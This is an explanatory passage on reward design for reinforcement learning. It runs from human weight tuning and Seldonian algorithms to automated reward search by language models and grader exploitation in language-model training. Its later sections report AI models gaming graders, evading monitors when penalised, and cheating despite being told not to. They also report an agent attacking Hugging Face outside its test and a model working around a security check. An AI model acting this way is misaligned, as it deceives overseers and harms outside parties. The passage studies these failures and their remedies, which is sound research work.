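In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft has to land between two flags. In their earlier study, people only chose between two finished rewards. One of the researchers had picked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips, and the practitioners could watch 15 of these pairs. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the return of both runs in each pair under the new weights. Six of them also saw the coefficient. None of the 11 trained an agent while tuning.

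The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward and counted how often the craft touched down on the pad. Success averaged 63% for the people who saw the coefficient and 20% for those who didn't.

| Final coefficient | Saw it while tuning? | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
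| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.24 | No | 0% |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant ($p = 0.042$), but with so few people, one or two different results could have made it non-significant. The individual scores are more informative. Policies trained on the two highest-scoring rewards landed excellently, but a policy trained on a reward that scored 0.62 succeeded every time, while one trained on a reward that scored 0.68 never did. Without ties, a score of 0.68 means that the reward agrees with the person on 84% of the pairs. The coefficient weights all pairs equally, so it can't show whether the other 16% are the ones that matter for landing.

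Even the 100% results don't rule out failures. Each figure pools 125 landings, from five training runs with five saved policies each and five landings per policy. If the landings were independent, 125 successes would put the failure rate at no more than 2.4%, with 95% confidence. But if success depended entirely on the training run, there would be only five independent observations, and at the same confidence level up to 45% of future training runs on the same reward could fail.

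People who saw the coefficient reported a lower workload (2.8 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale), but still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Muslimani and colleagues therefore wrote a program that learns the weights by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. They proved that, in the limit where the smooth version becomes the exact one, a reward is optimal if and only if it orders every pair in the data as the person did. The proof assumes that the person made no mistakes and that some reward the program can represent fits all the pairs. Rewards learned from the 148 comparisons led to landings on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 100% for the game's standard reward.

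Even a perfect coefficient would guarantee agreement only on the runs the person ranked, and the trained policy may behave unlike any of them.

### Returning a policy only if it passes a test

A learning algorithm can carry out the final test itself. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed algorithms that they call *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, $g$, for which zero or less is acceptable, and the largest acceptable probability of a violation, $\eta$. If $D$ is the data and $a(D)$ is whatever the algorithm returns, the algorithm must satisfy

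$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \leq 0\big) \geq 1 - \eta$$

The algorithm first splits the data in two. It uses one part to pick a single candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test. It uses the other part to calculate a confidence limit on $g$ for that candidate. If the limit is acceptable, it returns the candidate, and otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The second part provides a fresh test because it had no influence on the choice.

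Hoeffding's inequality is one way to calculate the limit. It works for averages of any measure with a known range, but this generality makes it looser than the clean-run formula. After 100 runs without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 12% on the failure rate, compared with 3% from the clean-run formula.

The version for reinforcement learning compares a new policy with one already in use. Let $u(\tau)$ measure how undesirable a run is, for instance 1 if something bad happens and 0 if not. Then

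$$g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[u(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}[u(\tau)]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the old policy. The new policy is acceptable if it causes no more undesirable behaviour on average than the old one. The user only has to recognise bad behaviour in a run and doesn't need to know which policies cause it. All the data come from the old policy. The algorithm estimates the effects of a new one by giving more weight to the recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce, so nobody has to try out a dangerous policy.

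Thomas and colleagues tested this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy chose the insulin dose before each meal, and $u$ measured how much low blood sugar occurred in a day. An ordinary algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though the reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm didn't return such a policy in any of 200 trials, and it could improve on the old policy after one to five months of data.

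The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy, as a share of all runs, including those that return no policy. If $\eta$ is 5% and the algorithm finds a solution for only 10% of datasets, half of the policies it returns could be unacceptable without breaking the guarantee. The limit also concerns an average, so a policy can meet it and still cause a severe episode on some days. If the old policy was dangerous, the new one may be equally dangerous. The supplement to the paper classes the diabetes algorithm as *quasi-Seldonian*, meaning that its guarantee rests on statistical approximations that are reasonable but not strictly true.

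Thomas and colleagues also state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. Someone who measured grasping through the single camera used in the 2017 experiment could have run the test correctly and still approved the robot that only appeared to hold the object. If a designer gets no solution, changes the reward and tries again, they are once more testing one policy after another and have to divide $\eta$ among the attempts.

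## Handing the tuning to a language model

The designer in the cube example changed a formula, waited for a training run, watched the arm and changed the formula again. Since 2023, researchers have handed much of this work to language models. These systems go through the same steps as a person, but they train policies on many candidate rewards at once. They differ most in what they use to decide which candidate worked best.

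### One round of Eureka

The best-known system is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023). A person supplies a task description, the simulator's source code without its reward function, and a task metric that a program can compute. The language model writes a batch of reward functions in Python. A program discards any that don't run, trains a policy on each of the others, and computes each policy's metric. The language model then receives the reward function whose policy scored best, with a report on how training went, and writes the next batch.

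*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark for such systems, and documents one round of Eureka on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In this round, the arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the check for coding errors, and PPO trained a policy on each for a million steps. The policy trained on the best reward, A, succeeded 89% of the time, while the one trained on the worst, H, never succeeded. Eureka kept A and gave the language model a record of how the values of A's components, such as those for reaching, pressing and centring, had changed during training, which the model used to revise A.

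All eight rewards came from the same model and the same description. Someone who tries one reward at a time could easily have started with one like H and spent hours repairing it. (Each reward trained only one policy, so part of the spread may be luck.)

Ma and colleagues call the record of the components *reward reflection*. A success rate of zero doesn't show what went wrong, but the components can. If the reaching component rises to its maximum while the pressing component stays at zero, the arm is evidently getting to the button without pressing it, and the next reward can reward pressing more heavily. On nine of their tasks, reporting only the metric lowered the average score by 28.6%.

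### Eureka's results in 2023

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka with GPT-4 on 29 simulated tasks involving ten kinds of robot. Each search had five rounds of 16 rewards, and they ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 rewards per task. Eureka's rewards outperformed the task designers' own rewards on 83% of the tasks, and the average normalised improvement was 52%. The 83% corresponds to 24 tasks and seems to include ties, since Ma and colleagues write in their more detailed results that Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on those 24.

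The PPO settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which makes Eureka's result more impressive. But Eureka selected its rewards by how well they worked with those same settings, so they could be overfitted to that learner, as hand-tuned rewards can be.

Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones. A few correlated negatively and still produced much better policies than the human rewards did. When Ma and colleagues started the search from a human reward, the final reward outperformed both the human reward and the one from the ordinary search on every task they tried. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. This is consistent with the Hungry Thirsty study, in which experts ranked the four states sensibly but overlooked how the rewards would add up.

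Eureka searches for the reward whose trained policy scores best on $M$, so its main requirement is that someone first write this computable metric. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the automatic report with a person's written comments while teaching a simulated humanoid to run. The resulting gait was a bit slower than the one from the ordinary search, but a large majority of 20 people unfamiliar with the work preferred it.

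### Ranking policies without a benchmark score

*REvolve* (2024) uses human judgments instead of a metric. It keeps a population of rewards, and GPT-4 creates new ones by altering a reward or combining two. People watch videos of pairs of policies and choose the better one. Their choices become Elo ratings, as in chess, and rewards with higher ratings are more likely to be used to make new ones. People also write comments, which go into GPT-4's instructions. The drawback is that a wider search gives people more policies to watch and compare.

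Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, give most of the viewing to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. (The two Mas are different people.) Their system designs rewards for the racing game in which Sony's team had earlier tuned an agent, GT Sophy, by hand. The instruction was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, a language model writes ten rewards, a filter keeps five, and the system trains an agent on each. The vision-language model then compares all ten pairs of agents, using video and data from the simulator. A Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a ranking by giving each agent $i$ a strength $b_i$ such that

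$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{b_i}{b_i + b_j}$$

A person watches only the winner and comments on it.

Ma and colleagues ran ten searches with comments from a human and ten with comments from a language model. They counted a final agent as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. All ten agents from the searches with human comments were valid, compared with only three from the searches with model comments. Three of the agents from the human-comment searches also finished higher on average than GT Sophy. A few human comments per search therefore made a large difference, but they came from one of the researchers, who knew more about both racing and rewards than most users would.

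The vision-language model agreed with human experts on 74% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 79%. When the model had only the video, as the experts did, its agreement fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model evidently relied on the simulator's numbers for much of its judgement.

The filter was less useful. It ranks new rewards by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is calculated from the model's earlier choices. The coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict comfortably better than chance which reward would train the preferred agent, but a search collected at most 40. The system also trains its final agent for five times as long as the agents it compares, and Knox and colleagues suspected human designers of doing the same. The final agents remained valid after the longer training, at least when a person had commented.

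*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RDA, that goes further by removing the person from the loop. A vision-language model splits the instruction into subtasks, watches each policy, and gives every subtask a score between 0 and 1 with an explanation. The reward with the highest average score goes into the next round, where the model can revise both the reward and the wording of the subtasks.

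In one experiment, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Eureka's reward led it to throw the package, which still counted as a success. An early RDA reward led it to lean on the package with its torso. The vision-language model noticed the weak contact from the hands, and the revised code calculated

$$\text{contact} = \min(\text{left hand}, \text{right hand})$$

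and multiplied the reward for moving the package by this number. A humanoid that pushed with its torso, or with one hand, then earned nothing for the package's progress. In this task the success rate had already reached 100% by the second round, but the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search. Eureka's policy scored 0.28.

Across four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the benchmark's hand-written rewards, though Eureka had a slightly higher success rate than RDA. GPT-4.1 gave the instruction-following scores, and GPT-5 had selected RDA's rewards by a similar visual judgement. If both models overlook the same faults, RDA's advantage will look larger than it is. The throwing is obvious enough, however, that shared oversights can't explain the whole advantage.

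*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, October 2026) adds a more elaborate memory, a tree that stores every reward with its policy, training data, a video model's description of the behaviour and the lesson drawn from it. One language-model agent proposes a change, another criticises it, and a third picks which earlier reward to revise and how. The search can go back several steps if recent changes made the results worse. In three tasks with unusual gaits, human judges preferred ROOT's policies in 51% to 63% of comparisons with policies from earlier systems, so its advantage was small for at least one gait.

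Sadikoglu and colleagues also measured the gaits from the simulator's data, and the results show that a model's visual judgement can be far off. One rival policy, meant to make a four-legged robot trot, averaged 3.94 out of 5 from three vision-language models, but its measured score was 0.0%. That score multiplies survival, speed, foot coordination and smoothness, so failing at any one can bring it to zero, but a proper trot needs all four. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that scores from such models can't establish correct coordination by themselves. The measurements have limits too, since people preferred ROOT's policies overall for a sideways crab walk, although a rival had placed its feet more accurately.

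| System | What ranks the candidates | What is left for a person during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | A computed task metric | Nothing, once the metric exists |
| REvolve | People's choices between videos | Comparing policies and writing comments |
| Gran Turismo system | A model's choices between agents | Commenting on each round's winner |
| RDA | A model's scores for subtasks | Nothing, once the instruction exists |
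| ROOT | A model's descriptions of behaviour | Nothing, once the description exists |

In every case a person also has to supply the simulator and decide whether to accept the final policy.

### Fourteen methods in one framework

The papers on these systems use different language models, learning algorithms and tasks, so their results are hard to compare. BIRD, from October 2026, implements 14 published methods as settings of one program. It compares six of them on 21 tasks: ten from Meta-World, five from the standard MuJoCo simulator, four in which a robot arm assists a patient (Assistax) and two in which a humanoid walks or crawls (HumanoidBench). Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight, except for one method that trained four.

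REvolve did best on every group of tasks except HumanoidBench, where RDA came first. However, BIRD ran REvolve on the benchmarks' own scores instead of human preferences, so this result only reflects its use of a population of rewards. Among the other methods, none consistently beat another by a clear margin. Later rounds improved results less and less, probably because they mostly changed the weights of the reward's terms and not the terms themselves.

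The developers then switched 30 individual design choices on, one at a time, in whichever of three methods could use them. They repeated this on nine tasks with five searches each, and measured the change in score relative to the usual variation between searches. Only four choices clearly helped:

- testing the version of each policy that earned the highest return under its own reward at any point in training, instead of the last version
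- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work

The other 26 choices had small or uncertain effects, including some that seem obviously useful, such as showing the language model the simulator's source code or giving it tips on writing rewards. If none of the 30 choices had any effect, an average of about 0.75 choices would still look helpful by chance with 95% intervals ($30 \times 0.025$). Four is well above that, but one of the four could be due to chance.

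These results cast some doubt on the reasons given for newer designs. *R²E* (2026) keeps a pool of the best rewards so far, because a system that revises only the latest round's winner can lose a better one from an earlier round. BIRD tested a similar idea, always revising the best reward found so far, and saw no clear benefit. In ROOT, removing the whole record of past experiments cut the average measured accuracy on three tasks from 51% to 11%. The record contains much more than the best reward, which may explain the difference. But Sadikoglu and colleagues report only how much the selected policies varied between runs. They don't report variation between repeated searches, so chance in the search could account for part of the drop.

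BIRD's developers next tried to build a better method from simple parts, starting with RDA and testing 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. This produced ERA-U, which adds five choices to RDA. The language model describes its idea before writing the code, and the program tests the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward. The judge receives data on the simulator's state as well as images, and scores on a continuous scale. A reward stays in place until another scores higher. ERA-S is the same, except that it ranks rewards by the benchmark's own signal instead of the judge's score.

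Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. They kept those places when the developers left out every task they had used during development, so the result isn't just a product of picking the best of 24 configurations. ERA-U doesn't use the benchmark's score during a search, but it outranked every method that does except ERA-S. Its developers did use that score to choose among the 24 configurations, so they were tuning the program that tunes the reward instead of tuning the reward themselves by trial and error.

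BIRD also measured whether the search moves towards the reward that comes with the benchmark, its *reference reward*. It used EPIC distance, which ignores potential-based shaping and is 0 for two rewards with the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On Meta-World, the rewards from most methods stayed at a distance of around 0.2, and the average distance rose slightly over five rounds. Out of 40 combinations of method and task, the distance rose significantly in 10 and fell in 1. Rewards closer to the reference reward didn't score better. Later rounds apparently help the learner reach good behaviour without bringing the formula closer to the reference reward, as one would expect if a designed reward partly compensates for its learner.

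### Two raters and 257 videos

To find out what the scores meant, two of BIRD's authors rated 257 videos of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether the policy completed the task and, except on the MuJoCo tasks, how natural the behaviour looked. The table gives the rank correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark's score, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

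| Tasks | Videos | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

A low correlation can come from errors by the raters or by the benchmark. Here the raters seem to have been wrong on Assistax and the benchmark on HumanoidBench. On Assistax, the raters gave an average of 0.45 against the benchmark's 0.24. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the video often didn't show whether the tool was touching the right spot. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave an average of 0.10 against the benchmark's 0.33, because the reference reward gives credit for moving forward in the right posture even when a person wouldn't call it walking or crawling.

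Of the 67 walking and crawling policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The two scripted policies earned similar scores, one of them by hopping backwards, which shows that the reference reward itself is flawed and that the problem is not only the odd solutions training happened to find.

The worst case was an Assistax policy for scratching a patient's itch. It scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's separate reward for what patients prefer, but the search wasn't using that reward.

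Only two people rated the videos, both of them authors, so their ratings are a weak basis for fine distinctions. On the videos that both had seen, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Most successful policies also looked acceptable. Of the 75 videos rated high for completion, only 11 were rated very low for naturalness. But the findings about flailing humanoids and crushing force hardly depend on fine judgement, and they apply to ERA-U and ERA-S as well. None of the methods consistently achieved both success and natural behaviour on Assistax or HumanoidBench.

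The study also tested Claude Opus 5 as a judge. It was about as accurate as the human raters on policies with low or middling benchmark scores. On high-scoring policies, its ratings were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice the human raters' error. A method that relies on such a judge therefore gets its least reliable ratings when its policies are good.

### What a wider search changes

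A person with a few hours could not train 40 policies, let alone 400. For simulated robots, there is strong evidence that such searches produce better rewards than people do. In RDA's four humanoid tasks, the hand-written rewards led to success 8% of the time, compared with 42% for RDA. Handing over the tuning is clearly better for a task such as pressing a button, where success is easy to measure and hard to fake.

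The same search also creates more chances for a policy to rank first because of an error in the evaluation. Some of these errors are luck, and testing the winner again on new runs corrects them, as it does when a person tunes by hand. New runs don't help if the metric leaves out force or the contact is hidden from the camera, because the winner will score well every time.

BIRD's developers ran into this when a model scored videos in which the camera angle hid the part that mattered. The problem was found only when people looked at the videos. The developers also found task descriptions that were wrong. They expect stronger systems to widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless the search also optimises for naturalness. RDA's package task gives some reason to think this would help, since the humanoid's pushing improved once the judge looked at how the package moved as well as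 where it ended up. However, this works only for faults the judge can see and has been asked about.

Automation also makes it easy to tune rewards on the test data, which then no longer provides an independent measure of performance. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) applied the loop to a small language model learning school mathematics. Another language model wrote 50 rewards over five rounds. After each round, it received a ranking of the rewards by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the 1,319 test questions of the GSM8K benchmark. The best combination of rewards reached 0.795, compared with 0.609 for the basic rewards alone.

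Luck with the test questions can't easily explain a gain of 0.19, since the 95% interval around the best result extends only about 0.04 either way. Ahmadi and colleagues also trained the best combination three more times and got an average of 0.785, which makes a lucky training run unlikely. But all these scores come from the same questions that guided the search, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

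## Revising rewards while training language models

When the policy is a language model, as in the one Ahmadi and colleagues trained on school mathematics, a run consists of a question and the text the model writes in reply. A *grader* reads the text and returns a number as the reward, usually once, at the end. The developer tunes the grader by trial and error, like any other reward.

### What graders score

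Ahmadi and colleagues' model had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final number between another. Three fixed rules applied in every training run. One gives 3 points if both pairs of tags are complete. Another gives 0.5 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once and takes away 1 for each that doesn't. The last compares the number with the answer key. It gives 3 for an exact match and 0.9 for a number within 10%, and takes away 1.5 for a wrong answer and 2.5 if it can't find a number at all. The totals work out as follows:

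| Output | Format points | Answer points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number, all tags | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Number off by 8%, all tags | 5 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Wrong number, all tags | 5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct number, no tags | −4 | −2.5 | −6.5 |

A wrong answer with tags scores 10 points more than a correct answer without them. The format points are a kind of reward shaping, and they don't change the best policy here, because a correct answer in the right format still scores the most. But a rising reward early in training may only mean that the model has learned to use the tags.

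For programming tasks, the grader usually runs *unit tests*, which call a program with known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. When there is no answer key, developers can have another language model score answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. They can also train a preference model on people's choices between answers, as in RLHF.

Each kind of grader makes its own mistakes. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that grading against an answer key doesn't reliably distinguish sound reasoning from shallow pattern matching. Unit tests cover only the inputs someone thought of. A model grading with a rubric, or a preference model, can give a high score to an answer that merely looks good.

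### Why hard tasks reinforce exploits

Ahmadi and colleagues used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common training algorithm for reasoning models. The model answers the same question $G$ times. If answer $i$ earns $r_i$, its *advantage* is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

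Suppose the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If only one of 16 answers passes, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. If all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

An answer that fools the grader therefore has little effect on training when the question is easy, because correct answers earn just as much reward. On a question the model can't solve, it may be the only answer that earns any reward, and training then reinforces it as strongly as it would a correct solution.

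How failures are marked can also affect what agents do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the test environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brad Knox, who had earlier reviewed the driving rewards, examined how the evaluation was scored with two co-authors. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays an article in *Fortune*, an agent that couldn't answer got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. An evaluation doesn't train the model, so his explanation can hold only if training had used similar marks or the agents knew how the test worked.

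Cheating has an indifference point, as driving did under the driving rewards. If admitting failure earns 0, successful cheating earns 1 and getting caught earns $-c$, then cheating has a higher expected reward than admitting failure when its chance of success is above $c/(1+c)$. Any chance of success is enough when $c = 0$, but when $c = 4$ cheating has to succeed more than 80% of the time.

The grader could instead give some credit for admitting failure, say 0.3. Cheating would then earn more reward on average only if it succeeded more than 30% of the time. But a model with a 20% chance of solving the problem honestly would also earn more by giving up, so some attempts that might have succeeded would be lost. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a section on difficult tasks without a safe exit, and credit for admitting failure would provide one.

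### A test suite that accepts a wrong program

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns true for leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. The tests check 2000, 2021, 2023 and 2024. A program that only checks for divisibility by 4 passes all of them but is wrong about 1900 and 2100.

This program is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so 100 randomly chosen test years would still miss the fault about 47% of the time.

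Suppose the model writes eight programs, of which one is correct, three use the shortcut and four fail. Half pass, so the correct program and the three shortcuts each have an advantage of 1. Training reinforces the shortcut in three programs and the correct rule in one.

Someone reads the outputs, notices the shortcut and adds 1900 as a test case. Of the same eight programs, the correct one now has an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven have −0.4, so training favours the right rule.

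But a program that makes an exception only for 1900 also passes, and so does one that stores the five expected answers. If the model later writes either of these, it will get the same reward as it would for a correct program.

The designer can fully check each leap-year program by comparing its output with a trusted calendar for all 400 years of the cycle, provided the program can't read or alter the test. Most programming tasks have too many possible inputs to test them all.

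### Repairing the grader or punishing the model

Financiarul reports that companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other models to set up and monitor many of them. When a monitor detects an exploit, the developer can correct the grader so the exploit no longer works, or subtract reward from the outputs where the monitor found it.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends correcting the grader. METR warns that penalising detected cheating also encourages cheating that the monitor can't detect. It cites experiments in which models under strong pressure learned to evade the monitor, though it would like to see more such experiments.

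Suppose a model cheats openly in 27 of 100 outputs and subtly in 3, and the monitor catches 90% of the open cheating and 20% of the subtle cheating. The monitor flags about 25 outputs. If the penalty turns all the open cheating into subtle cheating, the monitor flags only 6. To the developer, cheating appears to have fallen by about three-quarters, but the model still cheats in 30 outputs.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 call for cleaning up training tasks and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit them. The guidelines reduce the danger METR describes by hiding the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, from automated graders. Training then puts less direct pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning, so monitors are more likely to find evidence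 of cheating in it. However, a penalty based on what the model does can still favour less visible actions.

OpenAI has also broken this rule by accident. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes training in which graders could see the chain of thought. OpenAI's evidence made it less concerned about these particular cases, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough training of this kind would make chains of thought less useful for monitoring, and says it is working on better internal processes. Someone checking only the graders' scoring criteria could have missed the mistake, because it lay in what the graders could see.

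Repairs can also involve the model and its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, it did things the existing evaluations hadn't covered. In one case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's server and worked around a security check that blocked it.

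OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. One cause of the failures was that the model was worse at remembering its instructions during long runs. Training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. But the replay covered situations where OpenAI already knew the model had misbehaved, and OpenAI writes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

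### How often models exploit graders

METR's 2025 figures come from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that newer ones have since replaced. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. A likely reason for the higher rate on RE-Bench is that the model could see the entire scoring program, but the tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different software to run the model.

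METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by using another model to review the runs. It tried both methods on the same runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inspecting high scores revealed three cases and the model review revealed four, but only two cases were found by both methods. If the methods miss cases independently, a standard estimate of the true total is $3 \times 4 / 2 = 6$, one more than METR found, though this estimate is very rough with so few cases. METR says its counts may be significant underestimates.

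Instructions alone did little to stop o3 from cheating, a behavior that training had rewarded. On one task, METR added four different instructions to the prompt and ran the model 20 times with each. o3 cheated in most runs both when asked to solve the task as intended and when told not to cheat. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real-world research. Yet when METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times.

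Cheating also makes performance harder to measure. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 20 honestly and passes 30 by cheating. Its success rate is 80% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure and 71% if the tester excludes the runs with cheating. METR tries to keep successful cheating out of its reported results, though it may miss some. The way testers treat cheating affects a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, METR said its figures were not robust.

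### When the tests reject correct programs

Tests can also be too strict. Professional developers had checked the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that still found flawed tests, as well as signs that models had seen some of the problems in training.

The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* report that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The overall rate is probably well below 59.4%, because faulty tests cause frequent failures and are therefore more common among the audited problems.

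If a test like this were used as a grader in training, a correct program would get no reward, and training would favour whatever happened to meet the test's unstated demands, including an answer the model had memorised. This test comes from a benchmark, though, and developers may check their training tasks more or less carefully than benchmark tasks.

### What else a model learns from exploits

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a model that learned to exploit real training environments. They first gave the model information about possible exploits, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in production and knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and it also became willing to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users, although the training had not rewarded either behavior.

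Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat, but not always in tasks where it acted as an agent. Preventing the exploits worked, and so did making the safety training more varied. Telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable also helped. With this change, the model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour, possibly because cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to break rules.

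Financiarul describes a similar effect in an Anthropic test. After a model was repeatedly rewarded for taking shortcuts, it was more likely to break rules in new simulations, and in a cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the answers.

A model may also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this *reward-seeking*. They studied versions of o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training.

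The researchers took two copies of each saved version and trained them further on invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that graders reward a certain coding style, $f$, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, they stated the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use $f$:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

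Here $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ is the other authority's. If one copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the other uses it in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap.

The gap tended to grow from the early to the late versions of o3. It stayed comparatively flat and near zero when the documents described a conflict between two authorities that weren't graders, so the later versions probably weren't just absorbing documents more readily. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit graders. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second model that had learned to exploit graders less strongly.

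The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. What the documents had stated about graders had a much larger effect on whether the late version kept its promise than on whether the early version did.

Safety training may change this, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave. They do show a difficulty with tuning a reward by watching outputs. As long as the grader rewards doing the task, a model that is aimed at the task can look identical to one that is aimed at whatever the grader rewards.

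### Evidence that repair lowers the rate

Some models now rarely cheat, at least in tests. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of models that included 25 scenarios for reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places.

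Both companies have worked on reducing reward hacking during training, and rates this low show that heavy reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce a model that cheats whenever it can. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from fixing graders. These rates also aren't directly comparable to METR's figures for o3, because the tasks are different.

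A low cheating rate in 25 scenarios also doesn't rule out cheating in others. If cheating depends entirely on the scenario, a model that cheated in none of the 25 could still cheat in up to 11% of similar scenarios, at the 95% confidence level.

OpenAI provides more direct evidence from its long-running model. It found that improving the model's results on evaluations built from real failures also led to safer behaviour in later use, so the model had learned more than how to pass those evaluations. However, OpenAI gives no rates and wrote only several weeks after restoring access.

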